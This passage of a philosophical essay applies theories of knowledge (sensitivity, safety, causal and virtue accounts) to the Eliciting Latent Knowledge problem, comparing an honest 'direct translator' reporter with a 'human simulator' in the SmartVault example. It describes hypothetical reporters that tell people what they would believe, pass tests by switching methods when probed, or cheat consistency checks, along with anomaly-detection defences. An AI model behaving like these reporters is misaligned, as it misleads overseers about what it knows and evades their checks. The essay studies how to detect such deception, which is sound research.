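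Accounts of safety differ on how many errors a safe answer can tolerate. On Pritchard's 2005 account, the simulator's answer is just barely not lucky, because it is wrong in exactly half of the nearby cases rather than most of them. It is unsafe on his later account and on Sosa's. If only one plan hid a theft and 100 protected the diamond, a "yes" would be right 99% of the time. Sosa would still count it as unsafe if the bad plan was close, while Pritchard could accept it if the bad plan wasn't *very* close.

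Timothy Williamson, another defender of safety, denies that closeness depends on probability at all. He also thinks that we may have to decide whether someone has knowledge before we can decide whether their belief is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes his version of safety useless for defining knowledge. It would also be useless for testing reporters. But the vault's owners can manage without a general theory of closeness by specifying the plans that their search might return and asking how often a "yes" is right among those. The answer applies only to that search, and a stronger search may find more ways to hide a theft.

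Another option is to measure closeness inside the predictor, as Sam Marks suggested in a contest for ELK proposals that the Alignment Research Center held in early 2022. The center's *ELK prize results* gives the example of a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. His first attempt takes one second, the next half a second, then a quarter, and the tenth is so quick that the whole movement falls between two frames. The translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator's answer changes abruptly from "gone" in the first nine to "there" in the tenth. One could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little.

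ARC's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes the world it represents, so an honest translator's answers would have to change greatly too. ARC knows of no measure of closeness that avoids this problem and reliably favours the translator.

### Holding the predicted video fixed

The conditions so far compare the reporter's answer with the facts. This is unfair to the translator when a thief fools the predictor and then drops the diamond, because the translator's "yes" is honest but neither sensitive nor safe.

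The fault in that case lies in the link from the world to the predictor. Christiano and colleagues already apply something like tracking to this link. One of their informal signs that a model knows a fact is that some feature of its computation robustly correlates with the fact, and this correlation improves the model's predictions. An honest reporter must meet a similar condition on the link from the predictor to the answer.

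Let D mean that the predictor represents the diamond as being in the room. The obvious condition is ¬D □→ ¬R(P), which means that if the predictor had represented the diamond as gone, the reporter wouldn't have said it was there. But the simulator also satisfies this condition in the ordinary case where the camera works, because a predictor that represents the diamond as gone will also predict a video of an empty pedestal.

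To separate the reporters, one has to block this route by holding fixed what a person would see:

(¬D ∧ V) □→ ¬R(P)

Here ∧ means "and", and V means that the actions and both parts of the video are as they actually are. The human simulator can't satisfy this condition because it reads only the actions and the video, so its answer stays the same if they do. The translator reads the diamond variable, so its answer changes.

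One can calculate the difference in ARC's Game of Life example. Suppose two histories of the grid have the same number of live cells in every block, but the object is in the right place only in the first. If a small amount of probability, ε, moves from the first history to the second, the translator's sum falls by ε. The simulator's sum doesn't change, because it gives both histories the same weight.

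The test shows whether the reporter has any access to the diamond variable apart from the video, which the reporter will need when the camera no longer works. It doesn't show whether a particular answer is anchored, because the simulator fails the test even in the plain case, where its answer is anchored.

The training data don't contain this comparison, which requires two states of the predictor that differ about the diamond but agree on everything a person would see. A person would give both states the same label, so one label would be wrong. A dataset with only correct labels can therefore include at most one of the two. Adding the other with its human label would reward the simulator. Someone could supply the correct label instead only if they knew which of the predictor's variables stand for the diamond, and anyone who knew that could build the translator directly.

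### Answers that vary without tracking

To get around the missing labels, several entrants in ARC's contest suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since only the translator's answers can differ between situations with the same video. This variation could be measured without knowing the right answers, either by how hard the reporter's answers are to predict or by how much they change when the predictor's state changes.

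The Alignment Research Center replied with a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, a number from which a program generates random-looking choices. This reporter estimates how probable a person who saw the video would consider each possible state of the world, then uses the seed to pick one. Suppose a person would be 90% confident that the diamond is there. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a number between 0 and 1 and says "yes" if the number is below 0.9. If someone changes the diamond variable, the number changes too, and with thorough scrambling the answer has a 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, chance of changing. But changing the voltage on an irrelevant wire is just as likely to alter the answer.

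This reporter also does well in training, because people are sure of the answers to the training questions, so the random number makes no difference and the reporter matches their labels. Where human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, simulation with a random number is too. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

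The random-seed reporter's answers depend on the predictor's state, and even on its diamond variable, but they don't track that variable. To track it, a reporter must say "yes" whenever the predictor represents the diamond as there and "no" whenever the predictor represents it as gone, even with the video held fixed. Its answer must also stay the same when other variables change but the diamond's location doesn't.

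A single comparison is weak evidence of this. If a person would be undecided between "yes" and "no", the random-seed reporter has a one in four chance of getting both members of a pair right, but less than a one in a million chance of doing so for all of ten independent pairs.

Even a long series of comparisons can mislead if the reporter works differently while someone is testing it. Abram Demski proposed using the reporter itself to set up hypothetical cases. The tester picks a different answer to some question and finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer. The tester then reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation, asks the reporter more questions, and has a person judge whether the new answers are plausible.

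ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed part of the predictor's computation, the "signal". While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person as usual. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of a hypothetical case and simulates a person answering questions about that case. Altering the signal takes a smaller change than realistically moving the diamond, so the procedure selects that alteration, and the reporter then gives answers that all seem plausible.

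Nozick's clause about methods applies to this reporter. The grandmother's relatives would have misled her if her grandson had been ill, but that doesn't make the belief she forms by looking at him insensitive, because she would then have used another method. Conversely, a reporter gets no credit for answers produced by a method it uses only when someone has altered the predictor.

### Objections to the two conditions

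Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, mainly because it conflicts with closure, the principle that someone who knows P, and knows that P entails Q, also knows Q. If the diamond is in the room, it follows that nobody has stolen it and covered the theft with a false picture. In the plain case, the simulator's answer to "Is the diamond there?" is sensitive. Its answer of "no" to "Has someone hidden a theft behind a false picture?" is insensitive, because it would also have answered "no" if someone had.

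A user who relied on the simulator could therefore meet the sensitivity condition for knowing that the diamond is there but not for knowing that nobody has secretly stolen it. Keith DeRose calls such a combination an "abominable conjunction". Nozick accepted this consequence and denied that closure always holds. The safety condition avoids it, because both answers are safe when hidden thefts are a remote possibility.

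This is a serious objection to an analysis of knowledge, but it matters little for a test of reporters. A fuel gauge can track the fuel level without tracking whether the gauge itself is broken, and there is no paradox in that. The simulator fails on the question of tampering, which is the question ARC wants a reporter to answer. Sensitivity is more useful here than safety, because the simulator's answer about tampering would count as safe as long as tampering stayed unlikely.

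Saul Kripke's objection is more troublesome. Suppose that in Henry's county the fake barns are always green and the real ones always red. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, but his belief that he sees a barn may not be, even though he seems equally well placed to know both. The same can happen in the vault if stored pictures always show the lamp beside the pedestal switched off, and in the hard-plan case it is on. The simulator's answer that the diamond is there is insensitive, because the search selects for good pictures. Its answer that the diamond is there *beside a lit lamp* is sensitive, because a stored picture would have shown the lamp off. But an irrelevant detail shouldn't make a reporter more honest. Holding the video fixed removes the problem, because the lamp then stays lit on the screen whatever happens to the diamond, so neither answer is sensitive.

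The main objection to safety is that people can know things they might easily have got wrong. Comesaña, in *Unsafe knowledge* (2005), imagines a Halloween party whose host doesn't want Michael to find it. Judy gives every guest the same correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the party will move to another house. One guest nearly comes in a realistic Michael costume but decides against it. Judy tells him where the party is, and according to Comesaña he now knows, though he could easily have ended up with a false belief.

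Defenders of safety can reply that the situation in which the guest wears the costume isn't close in the relevant sense, but they then have to define that sense. *Sosa's Safety Needs Supplementing, Not Saving* (2018) argues that the party example doesn't refute a later version of Sosa's condition, but that meeting this version isn't enough for knowledge.

One can build a similar case for a reporter. Suppose an intruder has arranged to replace the direct translator with a human simulator whenever a certain guard is on duty, and that guard nearly came to work today. The user asks about the diamond and gets a true answer from the translator. If the user's method is asking whatever reporter is installed, the user's belief is unsafe, even though the translator worked correctly.

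A natural reply is to describe the method more narrowly, as "asking the translator", so that situations with a simulator no longer count. But a narrow description can also make the simulator's answer safe. If its method in the hard-plan case is "simulating a person who watches a *working* camera", hidden thefts don't count either. Williamson distinguishes methods about this finely. He holds, for instance, that drinking pure water and drinking undetectably poisoned water give a person different bases for believing that the water is pure.

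Grundmann discusses a clock that works for only one minute a day. Someone who happens to look at it during that minute doesn't gain knowledge, because people rely on a clock to work all day. Similarly, a user relies on the reporter for every plan, whatever the state of the camera, so hidden thefts count against the simulator after all. But the user also intends to rely on whichever reporter is installed, so the intruder's replacement seems to count against the translator too.

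This difficulty affects whether the user has knowledge more than whether the reporter is honest. When we test a reporter with the video held fixed, we examine the installed reporter, so it doesn't matter how easily a different one might have been installed. But the reporter with the signal passes its tests by switching methods, so we still have to say when a reporter is using the same method in two situations. That requires knowing how it arrives at its answers as well as which answers it would give.

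## The view that the source of the answer separates them: causes and explanations

Alvin Goldman's 1967 causal theory holds that a person knows an empirical fact only if an appropriate causal connection links that fact to their belief. This explains why Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's example, because the coins in his own pocket make his belief true but did not help cause it. Goldman also described someone who seems to see a vase in front of them. A vase is there, but a hologram of a vase blocks their view of it, so their belief is true even though the real vase did not help cause it.

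The stored-picture case works the same way. The picture might be an old photograph of the same diamond, in which case the diamond did help cause what is on the screen. But Goldman's condition concerns facts rather than objects, and the relevant fact, that the diamond is still there after the attempted theft, had no influence on a photograph taken earlier.

In the SmartVault, people ask their questions before anyone carries out the plan, so the diamond's later location can't cause the answer. But Goldman's theory allows for knowledge of the future through common causes. If a man tells a friend on Sunday that he will go into town on Monday, his intention causes both the trip and the friend's belief that he will go. In the vault, the common causes are the plan and the present state of the room. They determine where the diamond will end up, and the predictor uses information about them to predict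 its location.

A causal connection alone doesn't separate the two reporters, because in the plain and hard-plan cases a working camera also connects the human simulator's answer to the diamond. Goldman himself came to think that causation was not enough for knowledge. In his 1976 example of the barn facades, a real barn causes Henry's belief in the ordinary way, but Henry still doesn't know that he is seeing a barn.

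A stronger condition, which adapts Goldman's to reporters, is that the answer must come from the predictor's representation of the diamond and not by way of the predicted video. Even in the plain case, the direct translator meets this condition and the human simulator doesn't. Holding the video fixed shows whether a reporter has a more direct route to the diamond variable at all, while this condition concerns the route that produced the answer it actually gave.

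For an answer to "come from" the diamond variable, the variable must be more than one of its causes. The variable affects the random-seed reporter's answer by a route that bypasses the video, but only as an irrelevant wire would. Goldman uses the word "appropriate" to exclude freak connections like this. The variable has to affect a reporter's answer *as* a representation of the diamond, so the answer must at least track it.

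### What it takes for the predictor to know

An answer can come from the predictor's knowledge only if the predictor has some. Christiano and colleagues don't offer a formal definition of knowledge, and they don't expect one until somebody solves the problem. But they do list informal signs that a model which gave answer A knew that another answer, A′, was better:

- The question is plainly about something in the world, Z, and A and A′ are very different answers to it.
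- Z has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can work out the answer themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the model's task, so the best output would be different if Z were different.
- Some feature of the model's computation robustly correlates with Z, and this correlation causes the model's loss to be lower.
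- On this particular input, and because of that feature, the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would have got if A had been the better answer.

In the hidden-theft case, let Z be whether someone has replaced the camera feed. The predictor forecasts a video of a diamond on its pedestal, and this forecast is accurate only because the feed is fake. A live feed would have shown an empty pedestal, and the same forecast would have scored badly. The predictor therefore shows the last sign for Z.

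It may not show that sign for the diamond. If the stored picture runs indefinitely and the theft leaves no later trace on camera, the forecast scores equally well whether or not the diamond is there. This isn't a serious problem for ARC, because the signs are meant to be strong evidence when they occur together, not necessary conditions. An honest answer about the tampering is also enough to reject the plan.

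Goldman's condition concerns what caused a belief, whereas ARC's most distinctive sign of knowledge is that a feature contributes to the model's success. A predictor might compute a variable that follows the diamond's location but never use it to predict anything. The variable would have the kind of cause Goldman requires, but it would lack ARC's sign because it doesn't lower the loss. ARC's sign seems better for deciding what a trained model knows, since training preserves what lowers the loss.

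But ARC's list describes the predictor and doesn't cover where the reporter gets its answers. A human simulator can be attached to a predictor that shows every sign on the list. Combining the two ideas gives a fuller requirement, that the answer must come from the same feature whose correlation with the diamond improves the predictions. This requirement is difficult to turn into a training method.

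### Penalising late variables

Since both reporters answer the training questions equally well, Christiano and colleagues look for a term to add to the loss that would penalize the simulator more than the translator. One such penalty is based on the order in which the predictor computes its variables. The predictor computes the predicted video last, because it has no reason to continue afterward. A reporter that needs the video is suspicious, since one that reads the diamond variable could use an earlier part of the computation.

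The reporter can read any of the predictor's variables, and the penalty counts all the computation needed to produce the ones it reads. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the rest of the computation itself without increasing the penalty.

Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events minute by minute. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond in minute 10, and the screen rips in minute 50. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor reaches minute 10. The simulator has to wait for the whole hour, because its answer depends on whether a person watching the full video would notice something wrong.

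In ARC's counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Suppose he tampers in minute 5 and would take the diamond in minute 20. At minute 5, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether he will steal it, but it has computed enough to show that nobody will believe he did.

A reporter can take a shortcut by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be there *or* people will believe it is. It stops at minute 5, while the translator must continue until minute 20. In the training data, people's confident beliefs are always true, so the shortcut is just as accurate there. If it ever saves computation on a training example, it also reduces the penalty.

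This reporter also shows that the stronger demand can't just exclude the predicted video as a source. Its false "yes" comes from the tampering, before the predictor has computed the video. The demand therefore depends on its other requirement, that the answer come from the representation of the diamond. The source can also vary from one answer to the next. In the plain case, this reporter may find an argument about the diamond itself first, and its answer then has the right source even though the reporter as a whole is untrustworthy.

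### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

Another penalty relies on the translator being specific to one predictor. To check whether a diamond is in the room, the translator might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If someone rearranged the predictor, the translator would produce gibberish. The simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with any predictor that represented those in the same way.

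Christiano and colleagues therefore penalise a reporter for working with many predictors, where "working" means that its answers look plausible to a person. They can't count all possible predictors, so they search for a simpler one that the reporter would also work with. In simplified form, the total penalty is

C(reporter) + C(predictor) − C(simplest predictor that works with the reporter)

where C measures complexity. The idea is that a translator does double duty. A description of how human concepts map onto the predictor already contains much of the information needed to describe the predictor itself, so the two together may not be much more complex than the predictor alone.

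The following numbers are invented and assume a predictor with complexity 100. The third reporter checks that the predictor is exactly the one it has memorised before simulating a person. If it finds any difference, it gives nonsensical answers.

| Reporter | Its complexity | Simplest predictor it works with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Human simulator | 30 | 40 | 90 |
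| Memorising simulator | 130 | 100 | 130 |

The translator wins here, although it is twice as complex as the ordinary simulator. The memorising simulator works with only one predictor, but it loses because memorising that predictor takes 100 units.

Now suppose the predictor has a complexity of only 5 but is just as hard to translate. The memorising simulator's complexity and penalty both fall to 35, while the translator's penalty is at least 60. The ordinary simulator's penalty can't exceed 35, so it now beats the translator too.

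A predictor can be easy to describe but hard to translate if it applies a few rules repeatedly. One that models low-level physics might track an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same laws. Christiano and colleagues concede that such a predictor must also encode which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start. That information includes everything it has learned about human psychology, so the predictor may not be easy to describe. They doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

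The memorising simulator depends on the details of its predictor but doesn't get its answers from them. Similarly, a receptionist who checks a visitor's badge before giving directions depends on the badge, but she didn't learn the way from it. A penalty that measures only how much a reporter depends on the predictor will not distinguish this kind of dependence from that of a reporter that gets its answers from the predictor.

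### Why a reporter's answers fit together

The source of a reporter's answers can also affect how they fit together. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 49% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. The predictor assigns these probabilities because the plans share a feature that helps with tampering. People can see the feature but don't understand what it does, so they would put the chance of tampering at only 1%.

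The diamond appears safe in about half of the predicted videos. In those videos, a simulated person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, because either would explain the picture. The simulator therefore gives each a probability of about 25% overall but hardly ever reports both together, although independent events with those probabilities would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, and these are independent in the example. Training could penalise the strange negative correlation between the simulator's answers.

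But a bad reporter could start with the simulated person's beliefs, look for pairs of answers with this kind of correlation, and adjust them to hide it. Its answers might even look more consistent than the translator's. Christiano and colleagues suspect that every consistency check can be cheated, although they think some check might make cheating take more computation than translating.

In 2021 they were most excited about a different idea, examining *why* the answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11, and both reporters' answers will fit this pattern. The translator's answers fit because it reports the predictor's model of the diamond, which has this stability. The simulator's answers fit because it searches for a consistent story about the video, and because the video has the regularities people expect.

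A "reason" here is a way of verifying that the answers are consistent. The least informative way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check whether they are. A better one might be that one neuron represents the diamond's presence at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a strong positive connection joins them. The researchers weren't sure this was the right account of a reason. They also considered that a reason might match up the parts of two computations, or identify relationships that hold for all inputs rather than just typical ones.

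They suggested three uses for such reasons, one of which is to reward a reporter when the reason for its consistency is simple. A few local facts about the predictor may explain the translator's consistency, whereas explaining the simulator's takes two stages, first from the predictor to patterns in the video, and then from those patterns to the simulated person's beliefs.

Another proposal is to prefer reasons that depend on facts about the predictor over those that depend on facts about the reporter. This is closest to the causal demand, but Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to define the distinction. Any explanation of a reporter's answers will mention both, since even the translator needs a way to map the predictor's internal states to answers.

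The remaining suggestion treats a reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models that stand for the same things. One would then compare

P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter)

with how improbable H was to begin with. If H had a prior probability of one in a million, the reason would have to be more than about a million times likelier under H than for a random reporter.

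The reason the answers are correct can therefore favour one reporter over the other, even when a perfect record of correct answers can't. If we find that the reporter contains machinery that searches for consistent stories, the consistency of its answers is no longer surprising and gives little support to H. Among ARC's ideas, this comes closest to what the Gettier problem seems to call for, because it depends on why the answers are correct as well as whether they are.

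### Whether the diamond appears for the usual reason

ARC's 2021 report gives an example of a correct answer that comes from the wrong source. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". But someone has hollowed out part of his brain and installed a tiny machine that computes the answer and operates his neurons. Christiano and colleagues hold that it would be plainly wrong to explain his answer by what he learned in school.

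Paul Christiano developed this idea into a research programme in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). He starts with training situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. He then looks for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and typical inputs, of why the model so often predicts this appearance. When a new plan also makes the diamond appear safe, he checks whether the same explanation still applies.

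For a predictor that simulates physics, the usual explanation for why the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next might be that the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation fails because the atoms weren't stable. It fails even for an atom-for-atom replica. The arrangement normally persists because small disturbances don't move the atoms, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to put identical atoms in the same places.

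This method works directly on the predicted appearance, so it doesn't need a reporter that answers questions. It would flag both the stored-picture case and the hidden-theft case, because in both the picture comes from something other than the diamond in front of the camera. Tests that score only the truth of answers can't flag the stored-picture case, where the appearance is true by luck.

One of Christiano's proposed experiments shows the same contrast in the Game of Life. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps. Two sensors lie 50 cells apart along a diagonal, and in the training set, whenever the second fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. The task is to recognise new cases in which two separate gliders produce the same readings by happening to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

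Real models will probably have many reasons for a prediction, and some tampering may get into the training set. Suppose three mechanisms account for 60%, 39% and 1% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. People are confident that tampering accounts for at most 2% of these cases, but they don't know which mechanism it is. The first two mechanisms cover 99% of the cases, so they might include every harmless one. If only the third makes the diamond appear safe under a new plan, Christiano's method rejects the plan as a precaution.

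The third mechanism might be harmless, which would make this a false alarm. A more serious false alarm occurs when the system does something new and good. If the training set contains no attempts to rob the vault, a clever defence against a real robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of Christiano's post, the user Vaniver replied that wanting to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case. This objection is strong because people want such a system for the plans they couldn't have devised themselves.

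Christiano's answer is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and look for the point where the causal histories of the two readings meet. The diamond's presence causes both readings when nobody tries to steal it, and also when a clever defence saves it. When a robber tampers with the camera and the plate, the histories meet at the robber instead. This is similar to Goldman's treatment of beliefs about the future, in which a shared cause connects the belief to the future event.

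The idea also gives a sensible result in the stored-picture case if the robber tampers only with the camera. The plate then registers the real diamond while the camera shows the picture, so the two readings agree by coincidence. But Christiano said only that the idea might work, depending on how one formalises explanations, and the Alignment Research Center had mostly set it aside until it had a formal account of them.

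*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account from December of that year, describes the center's shift from ELK to a framework organised around the "matching sampling principle". The visitor found ELK philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models, which is one reason to look elsewhere.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer explains the new principle, speaking for himself rather than the organisation. The principle is that, on average over networks with random weights, one can estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing its weights at least as well as by running it on samples. The analysis must not assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A user who trusts a reporter because of its track record makes this assumption.

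Winer's example is the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Each such number scores +1, every other number scores −1, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 600 that score +1 and 400 that score −1, the total is 200. Ordinary sampling divides this total by 1,000 and estimates 0.2. The mechanistic estimate assumes that the scores balance out and are unrelated to each other, so the 1,000 results give no information about the rest. It divides the same total by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.0000002. If the scores turned out not to balance, ARC would look for a structural reason rather than trust the sample.

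Winer lists anomaly detection as the last of five ingredients in the plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), marks it as optional, and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. The other recent posts ARC lists are largely about estimation, including one about a public contest to improve its algorithms for networks with random weights.

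ARC is still pursuing explanations, however. In *returning to arc*, a 2026 post, its returning executive director describes the plan as finding mechanistic explanations for how networks behave in training, using them to predict behaviour in new situations, and then building better loss functions from those predictions. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that people can find them with reasonable resources below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes explanations would help define a loss by the causes of what people observe, but ARC has done little on this recently because finding explanations at all is more likely to be the obstacle.

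### Cheap interpretations

All these proposals for distinguishing reporters by their source refer to the predictor's representation of the diamond. But the predictor's variables aren't labeled, so somebody has to decide which of them, or which function of them, represents the diamond, and there are far too many functions to choose from.

Suppose the training set contains ten situations and the predictor is in a different state in each. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of yes-or-no answers for the ten situations, and for each set, some function of the predictor's state produces it. If any such function can count as an interpretation of "the diamond is in the room", then any set of answers is true under some interpretation. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about language by showing how to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" so that its nouns refer to cherries and trees in the actual world,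 while the sentence remains true in exactly the same possible situations.

The human simulator already contains a function of this kind, since the belief it works out depends on the predictor's state through the video. One could therefore interpret "the diamond is in the room" as standing for any state that would make a person think so. Under this interpretation, the simulator's "yes" in the hidden-theft case is true and comes from the predictor's "representation of the diamond". The causal demand can't exclude the simulator until someone explains why this interpretation is wrong.

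More labelled examples help rule out arbitrary functions, since a function that just lists the right answers to ten questions will probably fail on later ones. But they don't rule out the simulator, which fits every label that people would give.

David Lewis replied to Putnam that some things are more natural candidates for reference than others, and that a correct interpretation favours them. In machine learning, the counterpart would be to prefer simple translations. But if a predictor represents the world as physical fields, a translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to diamonds. Christiano and colleagues point out that each extra layer can make the translation more complex, while the complexity of simulating a person stays the same. If the gap between the predictor's concepts and ours is large enough, a preference for simplicity will select the wrong interpretation.

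One can also look at how training formed a variable. Many philosophers think that what a name refers to depends partly on how people introduced it. Similarly, a variable might represent diamonds because of what it responded to when training formed it. Winer gives a separate reason to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could discover the source of its answers from the finished network, so ARC hopes to record each structure as training creates it. But if every diamond in training also looked like a diamond on camera, a variable's history can't show whether it represents diamonds or their appearance on camera.

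The most convincing reply appeals to how the predictor uses the variable. Its representation of the diamond should affect its predictions about the weight on the pressure plate, the contents of the robber's bag, and what a guard will find on opening the door. Changing the variable should change all these predictions together, just as moving a real diamond would change the outcomes. A function invented to fit the labels has no such effects, because the predictor doesn't use it. The predictor's forecasts don't depend on the simulator's inference either, because that inference takes place in the reporter. ARC's requirement that a feature lower the loss serves the same purpose.

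A predictor that models people is still a problem for this reply, because it might have its own variable for "people think there is a diamond" and use it to predict what the guards will do. Christiano and colleagues mention this worry and suggest ruling out such a variable by its relationships with other variables. For instance, changing it should affect what a guard says about the diamond, but not the weight on the plate.

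That is practical when a single neuron represents each concept. In the hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, possibly more complicated than the predictor itself, and a reporter can easily "make up" the structure people are looking for. Researchers who examine the network directly have the same difficulty, since they need a way to decide which interpretation is correct. They would have to check whether interpretations of different parts fit together and judge which ones invent the concepts instead of finding them. Christiano and colleagues think a complete definition of those checks would be a plausible solution to ELK.

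## The view that ability separates them: competence and testimony

Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge by the knower's abilities. One reason comes from Linda Zagzebski, who argued in 1994 that adding independent conditions to justified true belief could not solve the Gettier problem. Her recipe for counterexamples starts with a belief that is justified and meets the new condition but is false, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. In the vault, this recipe turns the hidden-theft case into the stored-picture case. The viewer has good reason to think the diamond is there, and is wrong until we add that the theft fails.

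To escape the recipe, an account of knowledge has to connect a belief's truth with whatever makes it a good belief. Ernest Sosa connects them through skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his comparison with an archer, whose shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because it is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief, which is true because of the believer's skill. In the stored-picture case, the false picture corresponds to the first gust and the thief's failure to the second.

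In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) compares several versions of the idea. John Greco requires that the person's ability be the main explanation of why their belief is true. For Sosa, the true belief must display the ability, as a glass's breaking displays its fragility. Zagzebski's notion of an intellectual virtue is more demanding than either, since it also requires that the person can recognise, on reflection, support for their belief.

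### Whose ability a correct answer shows

To apply these accounts to a reporter, we have to decide whose skill we are judging and what the target is. Several things contribute to the human simulator's correct "yes" in the plain case. The predictor forecast the video correctly, the simulated person's way of reasoning led from the video to the right conclusion, and the reporter carried out that reasoning. Whoever chose the training cases also contributed, by including only cases where human reasoning gave the right answer.

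The reporter's answers are apt in all four cases if the target is what a person would believe. If the target is the truth about the diamond, the relevant skill belongs to the simulated person, and the answer is apt in the plain case but not in the stored-picture case.

In ELK, the aim is instead to report what the predictor represents. The direct translator does this by reading the predictor's variables. In the plain case, the simulator does it too, by reasoning back from the predicted picture to the diamond. That takes skill, but the skill fails when the camera stops working. On the ability view, then, the simulator's answer in the plain case is not at fault, but it comes from a different and more limited ability.

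The hard-plan case divides virtue epistemologists in the same way as the case of Henry and the barn facades. Henry looks at a real barn with normal eyesight, so his success seems to be due to his ability. Sosa accepts that Henry knows he is seeing a barn, but says that Henry lacks a further kind of knowledge, which Sosa calls reflective.

Another response is that Henry has no ability to recognise barns in a place full of fakes. Pritchard replies with the example of a pianist playing in a room that could flood at any moment. She couldn't play underwater, but the room is dry, and she is using the same ability as on any other day. Similarly, the simulated person in the hard-plan case could easily have been looking at a false picture, but they are looking at a true one and interpreting it with ordinary skill.

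Pritchard concludes that ability doesn't guarantee safety. A belief is safe if it couldn't easily have been false. So he holds that someone knows something if and only if their belief is true and safe, and this success is to a significant degree creditable to their abilities. If the search could easily have returned a plan that hides a theft, the simulated person in the hard-plan case has the ability, but their belief isn't safe, so they don't know that the diamond is there.

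### The broken thermometer

Pritchard also argues that safety doesn't guarantee ability. His example is Temp, who finds out the temperature of a room by looking at a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading fluctuates at random. But a helper hidden in the room controls the heating so that the temperature matches the reading whenever Temp looks.

Temp's beliefs are always true, and he couldn't easily have formed a false one. Pritchard thinks they are also sensitive, because the helper keeps the temperature matched to the reading. Yet Temp doesn't seem to know the temperature. Pritchard thinks this is because Temp's beliefs have the wrong "direction of fit". They should respond to the temperature, but the helper adjusts the temperature to match them.

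The human simulator's training record looks similar to Temp's at first. People train it only on situations that humans judge correctly, so it is never wrong in training. Suppose it would be right about 700 of 1,000 situations. If people leave out the 300 in which they would be fooled, its score rises from 70% to 100%, though its ability hasn't improved. The people who chose the cases seem to be responsible for its perfect record, as the helper is for Temp's.

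But the helper changes the temperature, whereas choosing a situation doesn't move the diamond. In each chosen situation, the diamond's position determines what the camera shows, which determines what a person would conclude and what the simulator answers. The simulator's answers in training therefore have the right direction of fit. The selection explains why the list contains no wrong answers, but not why any one answer is right. Similarly, a teacher who sets only questions that a pupil can answer is responsible for the perfect mark, but the pupil still knows the answers.

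A real counterpart to Temp would need someone who changes the vault to match the screen. Suppose the screen switches at random between stored pictures of a full and an empty pedestal, and a hidden guard adds or removes the diamond accordingly. The simulator's answers are then always true, and they are as safe and sensitive as Temp's beliefs. But the simulated person's skill at interpreting pictures doesn't explain why the answers are true, because the guard would have made the vault match either picture.

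The vault's owners could still use such a reporter if they knew about the guard. Pritchard describes a man who wrongly believes he is clairvoyant, whose powerful wife fixes horse races so that his predictions come true. Anyone who knows this can safely bet on the horse he names. A "reliable informant" can therefore mean someone with a reliable ability or someone whose information won't mislead you. The owners mainly want information that won't mislead them, but if they don't know about the guard, they can't tell when he has stopped helping.

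Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that Pritchard's ability condition fails to guarantee the right direction of fit, which was the reason for adding it. The condition is also hard to apply. In the guard example, the simulated person uses real skill to interpret the picture, but "to a significant degree" doesn't specify how much credit that skill earns. It is clearer to ask where the answer comes from. The predictor's forecast of the screen leads both to its representation of the diamond and to the simulator's answer, but the answer doesn't come from that representation.

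### Learning from speakers who don't believe what they say

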